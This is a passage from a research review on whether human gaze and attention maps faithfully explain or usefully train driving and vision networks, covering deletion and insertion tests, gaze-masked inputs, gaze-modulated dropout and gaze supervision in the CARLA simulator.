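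A model's written reasons, like its attention maps, may not show what it uses. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removed an object that a model had named as relevant from the camera images, and separately altered the model's written reasoning. Across four driving models, it found only a weak link between the reasoning and the path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested two driving models and found that deleting the written reasoning hardly changed the path of either. Both results concern text, but they are a reason not to assume that a network relies on an explanation it produced.

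A proper comparison needs a control like the random cells in Zhang and colleagues' test. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a testing tool for driver-assistance networks, makes such controls easy to run because it can blur or cover the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest, those it ranks lowest, or the same number chosen at random.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Saliency maps are an alternative to attention maps. *Order in the Court* (2021), which compares explanation methods for text, cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when saliency methods already exist. Saliency methods are the more natural choice, but they can also be wrong.

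The most common checks are the deletion and insertion tests. *Saliency-R1* (2026) describes both and uses them on vision-language models. In the deletion test, researchers remove pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and record how fast the network's confidence falls. In the insertion test, they start with a blank image, add the pixels back in the same order, and record how fast the confidence rises. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

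Suppose a detector is 90% sure that an image contains a car, and its confidence depends on only two of ten regions. Deleting one of them lowers its confidence to 50%, and deleting both lowers it to 10%. If a map ranks these two regions first and second, deleting the top four regions one by one produces total drops of 40, 80, 80 and 80 percentage points, an average of 70. If the map ranks them third and fourth, the drops are 0, 0, 40 and 80, an average of 30. The deletion score is the area under the curve of total drop against number of regions deleted. Some papers plot the remaining confidence instead, so a lower score is better.

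*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists choices that affect the test's result: the size of the patches, what replaces the deleted pixels, and whether the test tracks the network's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. For transformers, the design behind many recent driving models, it recommends blocking attention to a patch instead of painting over it. Painting over part of an image creates a picture unlike those the network was trained on, which alone may lower its confidence.

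A deletion test on a driving network would measure the change in steering angle or planned path instead of the change in confidence. Kim and Canny's masking test is close to a deletion test that removes one blob at a time.

### Human attention as an explanation of two detectors

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used these tests in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* to examine directly whether human attention shows what a network relies on. They trained two object detectors, YOLO-v5s and Faster R-CNN, on 69,400 road images from BDD-100K, a large collection of driving video and images. Both detectors draw boxes around objects in an image and name them.

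People then did a similar task, searching still road scenes on a monitor for cars, lorries and buses. They pressed the space bar when they thought they had found them all, then the screen went blank and they clicked where the vehicles had been. Forty-nine people searched one set of 160 images and 27 searched another set of 160. For each image, the team pooled everyone's fixations and blurred them by one degree of visual angle.

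The team treated the resulting human map as if it were an explanation of the detector and ran the deletion and insertion tests on it. They filled the removed areas with random colours in the deletion test and started from a black image in the insertion test. They ran the same tests on four gradient-based saliency methods. Two were versions of Grad-CAM. The team designed the other two, which keep the gradient at each location instead of averaging it, so they can mark particular objects more precisely.

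The human maps were usually more faithful than the saliency maps. They scored better on insertion in most comparisons, and on deletion for YOLO-v5s. For Faster R-CNN, the team's two new saliency methods beat the human maps on deletion. Liu and colleagues discount that result because the saliency maps for this detector were fragmented, which can distort the deletion score. Deleting scattered patches of an image may damage many objects at once, whether or not those patches matter to the detector.

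People who knew nothing about the detectors predicted what the detectors relied on better than methods with access to their inner workings. Liu and colleagues conclude that people and detectors probably use similar information to find vehicles, and that existing saliency methods fail to capture it. A simpler explanation may be that people searching for vehicles look at vehicles, and a detector's confidence that it has found a car depends mostly on the car's pixels. A map made by filling in the labelled vehicle boxes might have done just as well. The study did not include that control, so it does not show whether human gaze adds anything beyond the vehicles' locations.

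The result was the opposite for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Liu and colleagues tested two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, on 144 photographs from 18 categories, such as lions, pizzas and harps. They collected human maps from people who either named the object or explained why a given label was right. Both sets of human maps were less faithful than the Grad-CAM maps. The maps from people explaining a label were more faithful than those from people naming the object, possibly because someone can name a lion after seeing only its face, while an explanation calls for more of the evidence.

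Human attention can therefore be a good guide to one network and a poor guide to another, even when the people and the network have matching tasks. Driving is also a different task from the one in this study. Drivers do not search for every vehicle in view, and they can ignore a row of parked cars that the participants had to find. The detectors do not steer or brake. At most, the result applies to the part of a driving system that finds vehicles.

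### Agreement and faithfulness image by image

The individual images give little evidence that agreement and faithfulness go together for detectors, although the averages suggest that they do. Liu and colleagues measured how well each image's saliency map agreed with the human map and how faithful it was, then calculated the correlation between the two.

| Detector | Test of faithfulness | Correlation with agreement | p-value |
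|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-v5s | Insertion | 0.18 | below 0.001 |
| YOLO-v5s | Deletion | −0.03 | 0.525 |
| Faster R-CNN | Insertion | 0.09 | 0.023 |
| Faster R-CNN | Deletion | −0.04 | 0.275 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common. By insertion, this is about 3% for YOLO-v5s and less than 1% for Faster R-CNN. By deletion, there is no detectable relationship. The p-values also seem to overstate the evidence. They fit a sample of somewhat more than 600, about what 320 images provide if each is counted twice, once for each of the team's two saliency methods. But two maps of the same image are not independent, and with 320 images a correlation of 0.09 would not be significant.

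These figures matter for anyone who wants to use gaze to judge a network frame by frame. If a saliency map closely matches human attention in one image and not in another, that is almost no reason to think the first map is more faithful. The study also found that maps tuned to human attention matched it better in images degraded by darkness, glare or blur than in clear ones, with a correlation of 0.71 against 0.65 for YOLO-v5s, but their faithfulness did not differ significantly between the two groups.

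### Tuning saliency maps towards human attention

Because the human maps had done so well with the detectors, Liu and colleagues used them to improve the saliency maps. Their method leaves the detector unchanged and adjusts only the calculation that produces the map. An ordinary gradient-based map multiplies the activity in each part of a layer by its gradient and sums the results, and the new method adds three steps to this calculation.

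- It multiplies positive and negative values by separate learned factors, for both the gradients and the activity. An ordinary method might simply discard the negative ones.
- It blurs the gradients and the finished map with two Gaussians of learned width and height.
- It scales each detected object's map by its area, so that small objects count as much as large ones, because people searching a scene tend to look at small objects more.

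The method has only eight adjustable numbers, four for the factors and four for the blurs. The team chose the values that made the maps most similar to the human maps in one set of 160 images, then tested them on the other set, where agreement was above 0.7. The next table shows how much the steps contributed in a separate comparison. Higher is better in every column.

| Saliency map | Agreement (CC) | Deletion | Insertion |
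|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-v5s, no added steps | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.010 |
| YOLO-v5s, blurring only | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.081 |
| YOLO-v5s, all three steps | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.084 |
| Faster R-CNN, no added steps | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.056 |
| Faster R-CNN, blurring only | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.132 |
| Faster R-CNN, all three steps | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.129 |

Tuning towards human attention raised both agreement and faithfulness for YOLO-v5s. For Faster R-CNN, it raised agreement and the insertion score but lowered the deletion score. The settings also worked on 5,000 everyday photographs from another collection, but they beat plain Grad-CAM only narrowly, scoring 0.756 against 0.741 for deletion and 0.133 against 0.109 for insertion.

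Blurring alone accounts for over nine-tenths of the improvement on YOLO-v5s, probably because the original maps consisted of small spots and blurring spreads each spot over more of the vehicle. This brings the map closer to a human map, which is itself blurred, and makes the insertion test reveal a recognisable piece of a car instead of specks. The eight numbers are the same for every image, so they cannot encode where people look in a particular scene. The method mainly learned from human attention how much to blur, and a fixed blur chosen without any human data might have worked nearly as well.

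For the classifiers, the tuned maps agreed better with human attention in most cases but were usually slightly less faithful than the original maps. The exception was Xception, where the insertion score rose. This fits the earlier finding that human maps were a poor guide to what the classifiers relied on. Making an explanation more like human attention helps when the network already uses what people look at, but otherwise it hides the fact that the network uses something else.

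Tuned maps are unsuitable for judging a driving network by its agreement with gaze, because tuning changes the explanation but not the network. A network that relied on the wrong things would get a more human-looking map without driving any better, and its agreement score would partly measure how well the tuning had worked.

### Attention trained on human labels

A different approach is to train the network's own attention to match what people consider important. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, did this with networks that read a sentence and judge how one person or thing in it regards or affects another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", for instance, the relation is a harmful one. Annotators had marked the words that express the relation, here "hurt". During training, the network received a penalty for wrong answers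 and an additional penalty for misplaced attention:

loss = classification error + 0.3 × KL(human labels, attention weights)

The second term is the same divergence researchers use to score gaze predictors. The human map divides attention equally among the marked words, or among all words when there is no relation to find.

To test faithfulness, the team replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and found the word whose replacement most reduced the network's confidence. They counted how many words someone would have to check, in order of attention weight, before reaching it. On GFBF, a dataset about good and bad effects, training on human labels cut that number from about 8.5 to 2 when the network's answer was correct.

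In a second dataset, MPQA, which covers opinions in news reports, training made the attention maps look better to people but did not make them a better guide to what the network used. In about 700 judgements, online workers preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained attention in 18.0%, with the rest tied. Someone checking words from the highest trained attention weight down still had to check 17 on average to find the most influential one. The words ranked above it held 69% of the total weight, which is worse than the 50% expected from a random order.

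The network's accuracy also rose, from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA when it had to judge only the kind of opinion. Better performance and more human-looking attention together therefore don't prove that the attention shows what the network relies on. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a network may reach its answer in a different way from the one its attention weights show.

They suspect that the labels explain why the two datasets gave different results. The marked phrases in GFBF average fewer than two words, while those in MPQA average more than four and include words the network does not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". If this is right, it counts against using gaze as a training signal, because a gaze map has no sharp edges and also covers whatever surrounds the object the driver was looking at.

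### What makes people trust an explanation

A misleading map would do little harm if people trusted only faithful explanations. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do by asking 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to decide whether to recommend image classifiers that were supposedly 97% accurate. For each classifier, participants saw a picture with highlighted regions and a score for how faithfully the highlighting reflected the classifier. The researchers invented both so they could combine them freely. The highlighted regions were either correct by expert knowledge or plainly irrelevant, and the score was either very high or very low.

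The participants, who were students and doctors, judged classifiers for two butterfly tasks and one chest X-ray task. The team taught both groups to tell two butterfly species apart, but taught only the students to tell male butterflies from female ones. It taught neither group about the X-rays, on which the doctors were already experts. Each group was therefore expert in some tasks and not in others, which helps separate the effect of expertise from other differences between students and doctors.

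Experts based their ratings on whether the highlighting matched what they knew. Sensible highlighting raised their ratings by 0.95 to 1.81 points on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend), and all the differences were statistically significant. The faithfulness score did not significantly affect their ratings. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores. Participants without the relevant knowledge tended to rely on the faithfulness score, but the evidence for this is weak because only one of the four comparisons was significant.

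The study is small and did not involve driving. But most adults looking at a road scene are more like the experts than the novices, because they have firm ideas about what a driver should watch. They would probably trust a map that highlights the pedestrian and distrust one that highlights the kerb, regardless of which had determined the steering. Palazzi and colleagues' viewers, who felt safer with a network's predicted gaze than with a real driver's, seem to have judged similarly.

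Trusting a map is also different from learning from it. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports experiments on how much attention-based explanations improve people's understanding of a network, and concludes that attention does not serve as an explanation. Han and colleagues showed participants a faithfulness score beside each picture, but papers on driving networks often present attention maps without one.

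## Driving networks that receive a predicted gaze map

Attention maps taken from inside a driving network may not show what the network uses, so some researchers have instead given it a map of predicted human gaze. A separate gaze predictor produces this map for each frame. The map darkens parts of the image, sets the dropout rate in each region, or selects regions for high resolution. The predictor has to run whenever the car drives, which isn't necessary in designs that use gaze only as a training penalty. Three papers from 2019 tried these designs and reported lower errors, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from human gaze.

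### Masking the image

In *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents*, Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues (2019) had people drive in a virtual-reality version of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, while a headset tracked their eyes. They trained a gaze predictor on 2.7 hours of these recordings, modelling it on the DR(eye)VE predictor and adding a separate branch for each navigation command, such as "turn left".

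The driving networks learned to copy CARLA's autopilot rather than a human driver. They predicted its throttle, brake and steering from one camera image, the car's speed and the navigation command. The autopilot reads the positions of all road users directly from the simulator and follows fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights. Human gaze is therefore no evidence of how the autopilot chose its actions, and it can help the networks only by marking things that the autopilot's rules also depend on.

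The team masked the images in three ways. A hard mask multiplies each pixel by the gaze map, so places with no predicted gaze turn black. A soft mask only dims them:

M = λI + (1 − λ)(I × F)

Here, I is the image, F is the gaze map and λ is the share of brightness that remains where F is zero. The fixed mask is a hard mask that uses the average human gaze map for every frame. A fifth network has two branches, one for the raw image and one for the hard-masked image. The table gives the errors on 150,000 test frames, averaged over three training runs.

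| Input to the driving network | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 0.0153 | 0.0143 |
| Soft mask | 0.0162 | 0.0142 |
| Hard mask | 0.0168 | 0.0146 |
| Fixed central mask | 0.0385 | 0.0381 |
| Raw image and hard mask, in two branches | 0.0114 | 0.0125 |

The two-branch network's absolute error is 25.5% lower than the raw network's, and its squared error is 12.6% lower. It also learned faster, and after 60,000 training steps it already performed better than every other network did at the end of training.

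The hard mask alone raised the absolute error by 10%. Results improved only when the network also received the raw image, through a second set of convolutional layers. A network with two branches has more capacity than one with a single branch, and the team did not train a version that received the raw image in both branches, or the fixed mask in the second. The larger network could therefore account for some or all of the 25.5% improvement.

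The best evidence that predicted gaze helps comes from comparing the hard mask with the fixed mask, which remove similar amounts of the image. The fixed mask more than doubled the error, so the predicted maps must have kept something useful that the average map removed. This may be the objects people looked at, but it may also be information about motion. The gaze predictor uses a sequence of frames, while the driving network receives one frame at a time, so the shape of the mask may show how things are moving.

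### Gaze-modulated dropout

Ordinary dropout switches off values with the same probability everywhere in a layer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, made the probability depend on gaze. With a gaze map G scaled from 0 to 1 and a maximum drop rate d, the chance of keeping a value is

K = 1 − d(1 − G)

They set d to 0.7, so a value where nobody is expected to look is kept 30% of the time, while a value at the peak of the map is always kept. They applied this dropout after the first two of the network's five convolutional layers. When the network drives, it multiplies the values by K instead of dropping them at random. This is the same as applying a soft mask with λ = 0.3 to the network's features rather than to the image.

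They recorded steering and gaze on five tracks in TORCS, a driving simulator, and trained the network on drives from two of the tracks. A companion paper, *Utilizing Eye Gaze to Enhance the Generalization of Imitation Networks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), gives the average steering errors.

| Map that sets the dropout rate | New drives on familiar tracks | Unfamiliar tracks |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform dropout) | 2.90° | 5.58° |
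| Fixed central blob | 2.84° | 4.67° |
| Predicted gaze | 2.84° | 4.27° |
| Driver's recorded gaze | 2.82° | 4.00° |

On unfamiliar tracks, predicted gaze reduced the error by 1.31°, or 23.5%. The fixed blob, which contains no information about the frame, reduced it by 0.91°, about 70% as much. The scenery beside the road differs from track to track, so a network that has learned to rely on it will steer badly on a new track, and any map that suppresses the edges of the picture will help. Gaze was also mostly central. The blob's correlation with the recorded gaze on unfamiliar tracks was 0.76, compared with 0.83 for the predictor.

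The remaining 0.40° could come from the content of gaze. That figure may be slightly too large, because Chen and colleagues chose the drop rate for each method by its average error over all the tracks, including the unfamiliar ones. They chose 0.1 for uniform dropout, where the rate made little difference, and 0.7 for gaze, where it mattered a lot.

Recorded gaze did better still, but it came from the driver whose steering the network had to predict. Drivers tend to look where they are about to steer, so their gaze may reveal how they will steer.

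Predicted gaze had a larger advantage on another measure. The team ran the network many times on the same image with dropout switched on and measured how much the steering varied. On unfamiliar tracks the variance was 4.36 square degrees for uniform dropout, 3.88 for the blob and 2.60 for predicted gaze. The uniform dropout rate was 0.66 this time, to match the average for gaze. The blob reduced the variance only about a quarter as much as predicted gaze did, though steadier steering isn't necessarily more accurate.

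Chen and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, in which the network steered the car. A person chose when to switch between a network for following the road and one for overtaking, and took over after each collision or lane departure. With predicted gaze, the share of successful overtakings rose from 67.6% to 88.9%. The average distance between infractions rose from 0.40 to 0.61 kilometres in traffic and from 0.48 to 0.79 kilometres on an empty road. The reported 58.5% gain is the average of these two percentage increases in distance.

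The gain in distance was larger on the empty road (65%) than in traffic (52%), so most of it can't depend on looking at other cars. Suppressing the scenery would explain the gain equally well. A closed-loop test with the fixed blob would have checked this, but the team did not run one.

### A high-resolution fovea

*Periphery-Fovea Multi-Resolution Driving Model guided by Human Attention* (Xia, Kim and colleagues, 2019) presents a driving network that imitates the eye. The network receives the whole frame at a tenth of its original width and height, along with two small patches at much higher resolution. A gaze predictor trained on BDD-A sets the position of the patches, using only the small version of the frame. The network predicts the car's speed one second ahead. The team trained the network on 5,588 dashboard videos, most of them 40 seconds long.

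They compared several ways of placing the patches. One puts them at the two highest points of the gaze map, which are usually side by side. Another draws them at random, with the probability of each point i depending on its value qᵢ in the gaze map and on a temperature T:

pᵢ = qᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ qⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the patches follow the map exactly, and a higher T spreads them more evenly over the frame.

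| Placement of the patches | Average speed error (km/h) |
|---|---|
| No patches | 9.6 |
| Anywhere in the frame, at random | 11.2 |
| Always in the centre | 9.4 |
| Two highest points of the gaze map | 9.1 |
| Drawn from the gaze map, T = 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Drawn from the gaze map, T = 1 | 8.5 |
| Drawn from the gaze map, T = 2 | 8.7 |

Random patches made the network worse than having none, so extra detail is not useful in itself. But placing patches at the gaze peaks beat placing them at the centre by only 0.3 km/h, and drawing their positions from the gaze map gained another 0.6 km/h. Patches in successive frames overlapped by 92% when placed at the peaks, compared with 32% when drawn from the map at T = 1, so much of the benefit may come from scanning more of the road. Xia and colleagues did not test patches scattered around a fixed central map, which would also scan more of the road.

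A control tested whether the network had lower errors simply because it used more computation. A network that used the same amount of computation on a single medium-resolution image had higher errors, except on two-second clips, where the errors were equal.

The improvement over the network without patches was significantly larger when pedestrians were involved (p = 0.002). The team identified these moments by searching written explanations of the driver's actions for "pedestrian", "person" or "people", and compared them with other moments at speeds below 36 km/h. High-resolution patches therefore help more around pedestrians, as expected when a distant person is only a few pixels tall in the small frame. But because the baseline had no patches, this comparison doesn't test whether patches placed by gaze help more than central ones.

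### Controls for the content of gaze

To find out whether the content of gaze matters, researchers would have to replace the gaze map with other maps that share some of its properties.

- **A fixed central map** keeps the centre bias and ignores the current frame. If it works as well as gaze, the network needed only to be steered away from the edges of the picture.
- **A gaze map from another frame** keeps the usual size and shape of human gaze maps but breaks their connection with the scene. Taking it from another left turn, for example, would also test whether the map does more than indicate the manoeuvre.
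- **Object masks** mark every vehicle, pedestrian, traffic light and lane line. If they do as well as gaze, the benefit comes from knowing where the objects are rather than from how people choose among them.

| Control | Makrigiorgos and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed central map | With one branch only | On recorded drives only | Yes, but not for pedestrian scenes |
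| Gaze from another frame | No | No | No |
| Object masks | No | No | No |
| Equal computation without gaze | No | No | Yes |

Object masks are easy to obtain in a simulator. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used CARLA's own labels to guide a driving network's attention during training. The network drove better as a result, especially when there was little training data. The study used no gaze recordings, so it doesn't show whether gaze would help more than object masks.

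A network can also learn which parts of an image to select. In *GGDriver* (2026), "gaze" apparently refers to image patches that the planner selects without eye tracking. Processing these patches in detail, about an eighth of the total, raised the planner's score on a planning benchmark by 6.0 points. Human gaze would have to work better than this kind of selection to be worth recording.

Each control needs a newly trained network, because removing an input from an already trained network exaggerates how much that input helps. *Leveraging Driver Field-of-View for Multimodal Ego-Trajectory Prediction* (2023) describes a network that predicts a car's path partly from the driver's field of view. Removing that input after training raised the average error from 5.99 to 6.60 metres, or 10.2%. A network trained without it had an error of 6.13 metres, so the input reduces the error by only about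 2%.

### Irrelevant cues in visual question answering

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found that human attention was unnecessary for a similar improvement in visual question answering, where a network answers written questions about pictures. They used a dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing, so a network that has learned to guess the usual answer from the wording of the question does badly. Earlier researchers had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points by training networks to rely on the image regions that people considered relevant.

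Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with cues that marked the wrong regions. With a method called HINT, accuracy rose from 40.1% to 48.2% with human cues, to 48.0% with inverted cues, which gave the most weight to irrelevant regions, and to 48.1% with random cues. A second method showed the same pattern, and the differences between cues were not statistically significant.

Their explanation is that the extra penalty kept the networks from fitting the training answers too closely. With human cues, HINT's accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On a dataset where the usual answers stay the same, its test accuracy fell too, from 64.4% to 61.3%. A network trained with a penalty that used no cues, and pushed the score of every answer towards zero on 1% of the training data, reached 48.9%.

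Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, replied that the usual tests are unfair because the image features given to the network often lack the relevant information. They found that visual grounding methods can be much more effective when the features include it. Human cues may therefore be useful under those conditions, but a rise in accuracy does not prove that they are.

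No driving study seems to have run this experiment in full by retraining networks on inverted, random and mismatched gaze maps. The random patches in the periphery-fovea model come closest, and they made predictions worse. But they changed the network's input, whereas the random cues in question answering changed only a training penalty. The dropout results also differ from the question-answering results in that the error on familiar tracks did not rise. This counts against the idea that gaze helped only by making the network fit its training data less well, although the fixed blob did equally well on those tracks.

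Experiments outside driving give mixed results. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared gaze-modulated dropout on 15 Atari games with object dropout, which drops whole objects at random and uses no gaze. Gaze dropout improved scores over plain imitation by 9.6% on average, and object dropout improved them by 13.0%. When the team added a misleading marker showing the player's previous action, the gains were 17.9% for gaze dropout and 11.3% for object dropout. Players have no reason to look at such a marker, so gaze may be most useful when the picture contains a misleading cue that the network could learn to rely on. The team also tested gaze methods in CARLA but left out object dropout because it trained too slowly.

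*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources of attention maps for a robot arm, using the maps only as a training penalty. Over six tasks, the arm succeeded in 59.5% of attempts without a penalty, 49.5% with uniform maps, 55.5% with central maps, 67.2% with maps from a general attention predictor and 73.5% with the operator's own gaze. The content of the maps clearly mattered, since uniform and central maps lowered the success rate while the other two raised it. A robot arm has to find a particular cup or button, so this result may not carry over to following a road, where the centre of the picture is usually a good place to look.

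### Where the network may look

Makrigiorgos and colleagues suggest that their design makes the driving network easier to interpret, because the gaze map shows which parts of the image the network is paying attention to. This is at best true of the network that receives only hard-masked images, since it cannot use pixels that the mask has blacked out. Even then, the map does not show which of the remaining pixels the network uses. If the mask leaves a pedestrian and the kerb behind the pedestrian visible, the network may use either or neither.

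In the other designs, the map does not limit which parts of the image the network can use. The two-branch network also receives the whole raw image. Gaze-modulated dropout leaves at least 30% of the signal in every region, and later layers can amplify it. The periphery-fovea model always receives the small version of the full frame.

Agreement with human gaze also comes from the predictor's training, so the score would be the same even if the driving network ignored the map.

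The mask could influence driving without directing the network to anything in the image. Jacovi and Goldberg raised this possibility for text, where the positions of selected words could reveal the answer. If drivers look left before turning left, a bright patch on the left of the mask could itself be a signal to steer left. Researchers could test for this by replacing the image with plain grey, keeping the mask, and measuring how well a retrained network predicts the steering.

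To test how a two-branch network responds to a pedestrian, researchers could erase the pedestrian from the masked image alone, then from the raw image alone, and measure the change in braking each time. None of the three driving papers reports such a test.

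## Driving networks trained to match human gaze

Gaze supervision uses human gaze only during training, to penalize the driving network for relying on different parts of the image than people looked at. Because the map that researchers compare with human gaze comes from the driving network itself, they can check whether networks that match people more closely also drive better.

*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) describes an early version of this training for Atari games, which penalizes the network for ignoring places where the player looked. One test added a misleading cue, text showing the player's previous action, to the training pictures. Over 20 games, scores fell by an average of 34.0% with the gaze penalty and 47.8% without it. Maps of motion in the picture brought very little improvement when used in place of the gaze maps.

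In *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues applied gaze supervision to driving in the CARLA simulator. They measured how well six versions of one network drove and how closely each agreed with human gaze.

### A network that may brake on the wrong cues

Imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert's actions. The network can learn to rely on a cue that accompanies an action instead of the one that causes it, a fault known as causal confusion. For example, if the training video shows a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, the network could learn to brake whenever the light is on. It would match the driver's recorded actions almost perfectly, but on the road it would not brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking starts.

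Biswas and colleagues suspected causal confusion in Learning by Cheating, an existing network for city driving. In its training, a teacher network first learns to drive from an exact overhead map, which only a simulator can supply. A second network then learns to copy the teacher using three camera images and a mark for the next point on the route. This second network sometimes drove through red lights or failed to restart when the light turned green. At other times it started on red because the opposing traffic had begun to move.

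The team used blurring to make saliency maps of the network. In one scene, where the car was waiting at a red light, blurring the base of the traffic light had the most effect. The team took this as a sign of causal confusion, since the base doesn't show whether the light is red. But this is a single frame, and the base can help to show where to stop. How the network drives is better evidence of causal confusion, because a network that sets off at a red light when other cars move is probably using those cars as its cue.

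### Seventy minutes of gaze

Seven licensed drivers steered through CARLA in a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes. Each was meant to drive a practice route and then four more. Three people could not finish because of motion sickness, and recording faults spoiled four routes. That left 17 drives of about four minutes each, or about 70 minutes in total.

The team discarded saccades and combined up to 30 gaze points from the previous 15 seconds into each map, whereas DR(eye)VE maps cover one second. The simulator records where in the virtual town each gaze point fell, so a traffic light can stay marked as the car approaches it. Moving objects are harder to handle, because a pedestrian walks about 20 metres in 15 seconds and the older gaze points presumably stay where the pedestrian used to be.

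### The triplet loss

The gaze penalty compares three versions of each frame. In the formula, φ is the network's internal state, a list of numbers from one of its intermediate layers, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two such lists:

L = max(‖φ(x) − φ(x₊)‖ − ‖φ(x) − φ(x₋)‖ + α, 0)

- **x** is the original frame.
- **x₊** is the frame with everything the driver did not look at blurred. The first distance is therefore how much the internal state changes when the ignored regions lose detail, and training makes it smaller.
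- **x₋** is the frame with the places the driver looked at blurred. The second distance is how much the internal state changes when those places lose detail, and training makes it larger.
- **α** is a margin. The penalty reaches zero only when the second distance exceeds the first by at least α.

For example, let α be 1. If blurring the ignored regions changes the internal state by 0.3 and blurring the looked-at regions changes it by 0.8, the penalty is 0.3 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.5. If blurring the looked-at regions changes it by 1.5 instead, the sum is −0.2 and the penalty is zero.

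The loss makes the network sensitive to the places people looked at, but does not determine how it uses the information from them. A network that set off at red lights and stopped at green ones could have a penalty of zero, as long as blurring the light changed its internal state enough. The change could also have no effect on later layers.

The team therefore added the triplet loss, weighted by 0.1, to the original control loss, which compares the network's driving with the teacher's. Even on frames from human drives, the network apparently learned to copy the teacher's driving rather than that of the person whose gaze it was learning from.

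Because it had so little gaze data, the team fine-tuned the already trained network instead of training a new one. It fine-tuned some versions on the human drives alone and others on a mix of those drives and about 600 minutes of driving by a rule-based autopilot. The gaze penalty applied only to the human drives.

### Driving scores and agreement

The driving score is the average over 36 simulated routes in six towns, two of which were not in the training data. Each route's score is the percentage completed multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. To measure agreement with human gaze, the team replayed the human drives, made saliency maps by the same blurring method, and calculated their IoU with the gaze maps.

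| Version of the network | Driving score (out of 100) | IoU with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no fine-tuning | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human drives, gaze loss only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human drives, control and gaze losses | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Mixed drives, control loss only | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Mixed drives, control and gaze losses | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Synthetic gaze, control and gaze losses | 10.76 | 0.13 |

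The version that matched human gaze most closely could hardly drive. The version with the highest driving score matched human gaze no better than the pre-trained network did. The correlation between driving score and IoU is −0.73 across all six versions and −0.36 without the version trained on the gaze loss alone, but neither figure means much with so few networks.

A simple explanation for the score of 0.42 is that the triplet loss has no term for steering or speed, so nothing in this fine-tuning preserved the ability to drive. The result shows that training can raise agreement with human gaze while destroying the ability to drive, but it does not show that attending like a person makes a network drive badly. Choosing among the six by IoU alone would have selected the one that drove worst.

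The version trained on human drives with both losses also drove worse than the pre-trained network. Biswas and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a small and different set of drives made the network forget some of what it had learned from the autopilot. This is plausible, since the 17 drives covered only five routes. A version trained on the same drives with the control loss alone would have tested this explanation, but the team does not report one, so the gaze loss may have helped, harmed or made no difference.

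The fairest comparison is between the two versions trained on mixed drives, which differ only in the gaze loss. Adding it raised the driving score from 7.81 to 9.61 and the IoU from 0.12 to 0.18, so in this case closer agreement with human gaze went with better driving. In a short conference version of the paper, Biswas and colleagues give only these two results and the pre-trained network's, and among those three, the network that drove best also matched human gaze most closely.

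### Synthetic gaze

The best driving network was trained on gaze generated by a simple program. The program selects an object and keeps the gaze on it with a probability that starts at 0.99 and falls by 0.01 at each half-second step. The gaze also moves on if the object leaves the picture or is more than 20 metres away. The next object is the most important one in view 80% of the time and a random lower-ranked one otherwise. The ranking, from most to least important, is: the vehicle ahead, pedestrians, stop signs, traffic lights, the vanishing point and oncoming vehicles.

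With these probabilities, each simulated fixation lasts about six seconds on average, at least ten times as long as most human fixations, so the program does not imitate human eye movements very closely. It mainly shows the network which objects the researchers consider important, using exact positions from the simulator. Biswas and colleagues argue that it worked better because it is a cleaner signal of what should determine the driving.

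The experiment cannot establish this, because the synthetic gaze accompanied the autopilot's drives, not the human ones. The autopilot's drives resemble the original training data, so they probably caused less forgetting. The team also did not train a version on these drives with the control loss alone. The low IoU is unsurprising, since the network learned from synthetic maps and the team scored it against a different kind. It may have matched the synthetic maps well.

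### How much the scores can support

Biswas and colleagues report no standard deviations, repeated runs or random seeds for any of the six versions. With 36 routes, completing one more route without an infraction adds 2.8 points to the average. This is more than the 1.80 points gained from human gaze on mixed drives, and more than twice the 1.15-point difference between human and synthetic gaze. When Porres and colleagues tested the same network repeatedly on other CARLA routes, its driving scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 8 points, although their networks scored much higher.

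All the scores are also very low, so even with the gains, the network fails on most of the test. The team used this older network because newer ones need far more data. Transfuser, a newer network, scored only 0.53 when trained on a similar amount. Gaze might matter less for a network trained on enough driving to learn the right cues.

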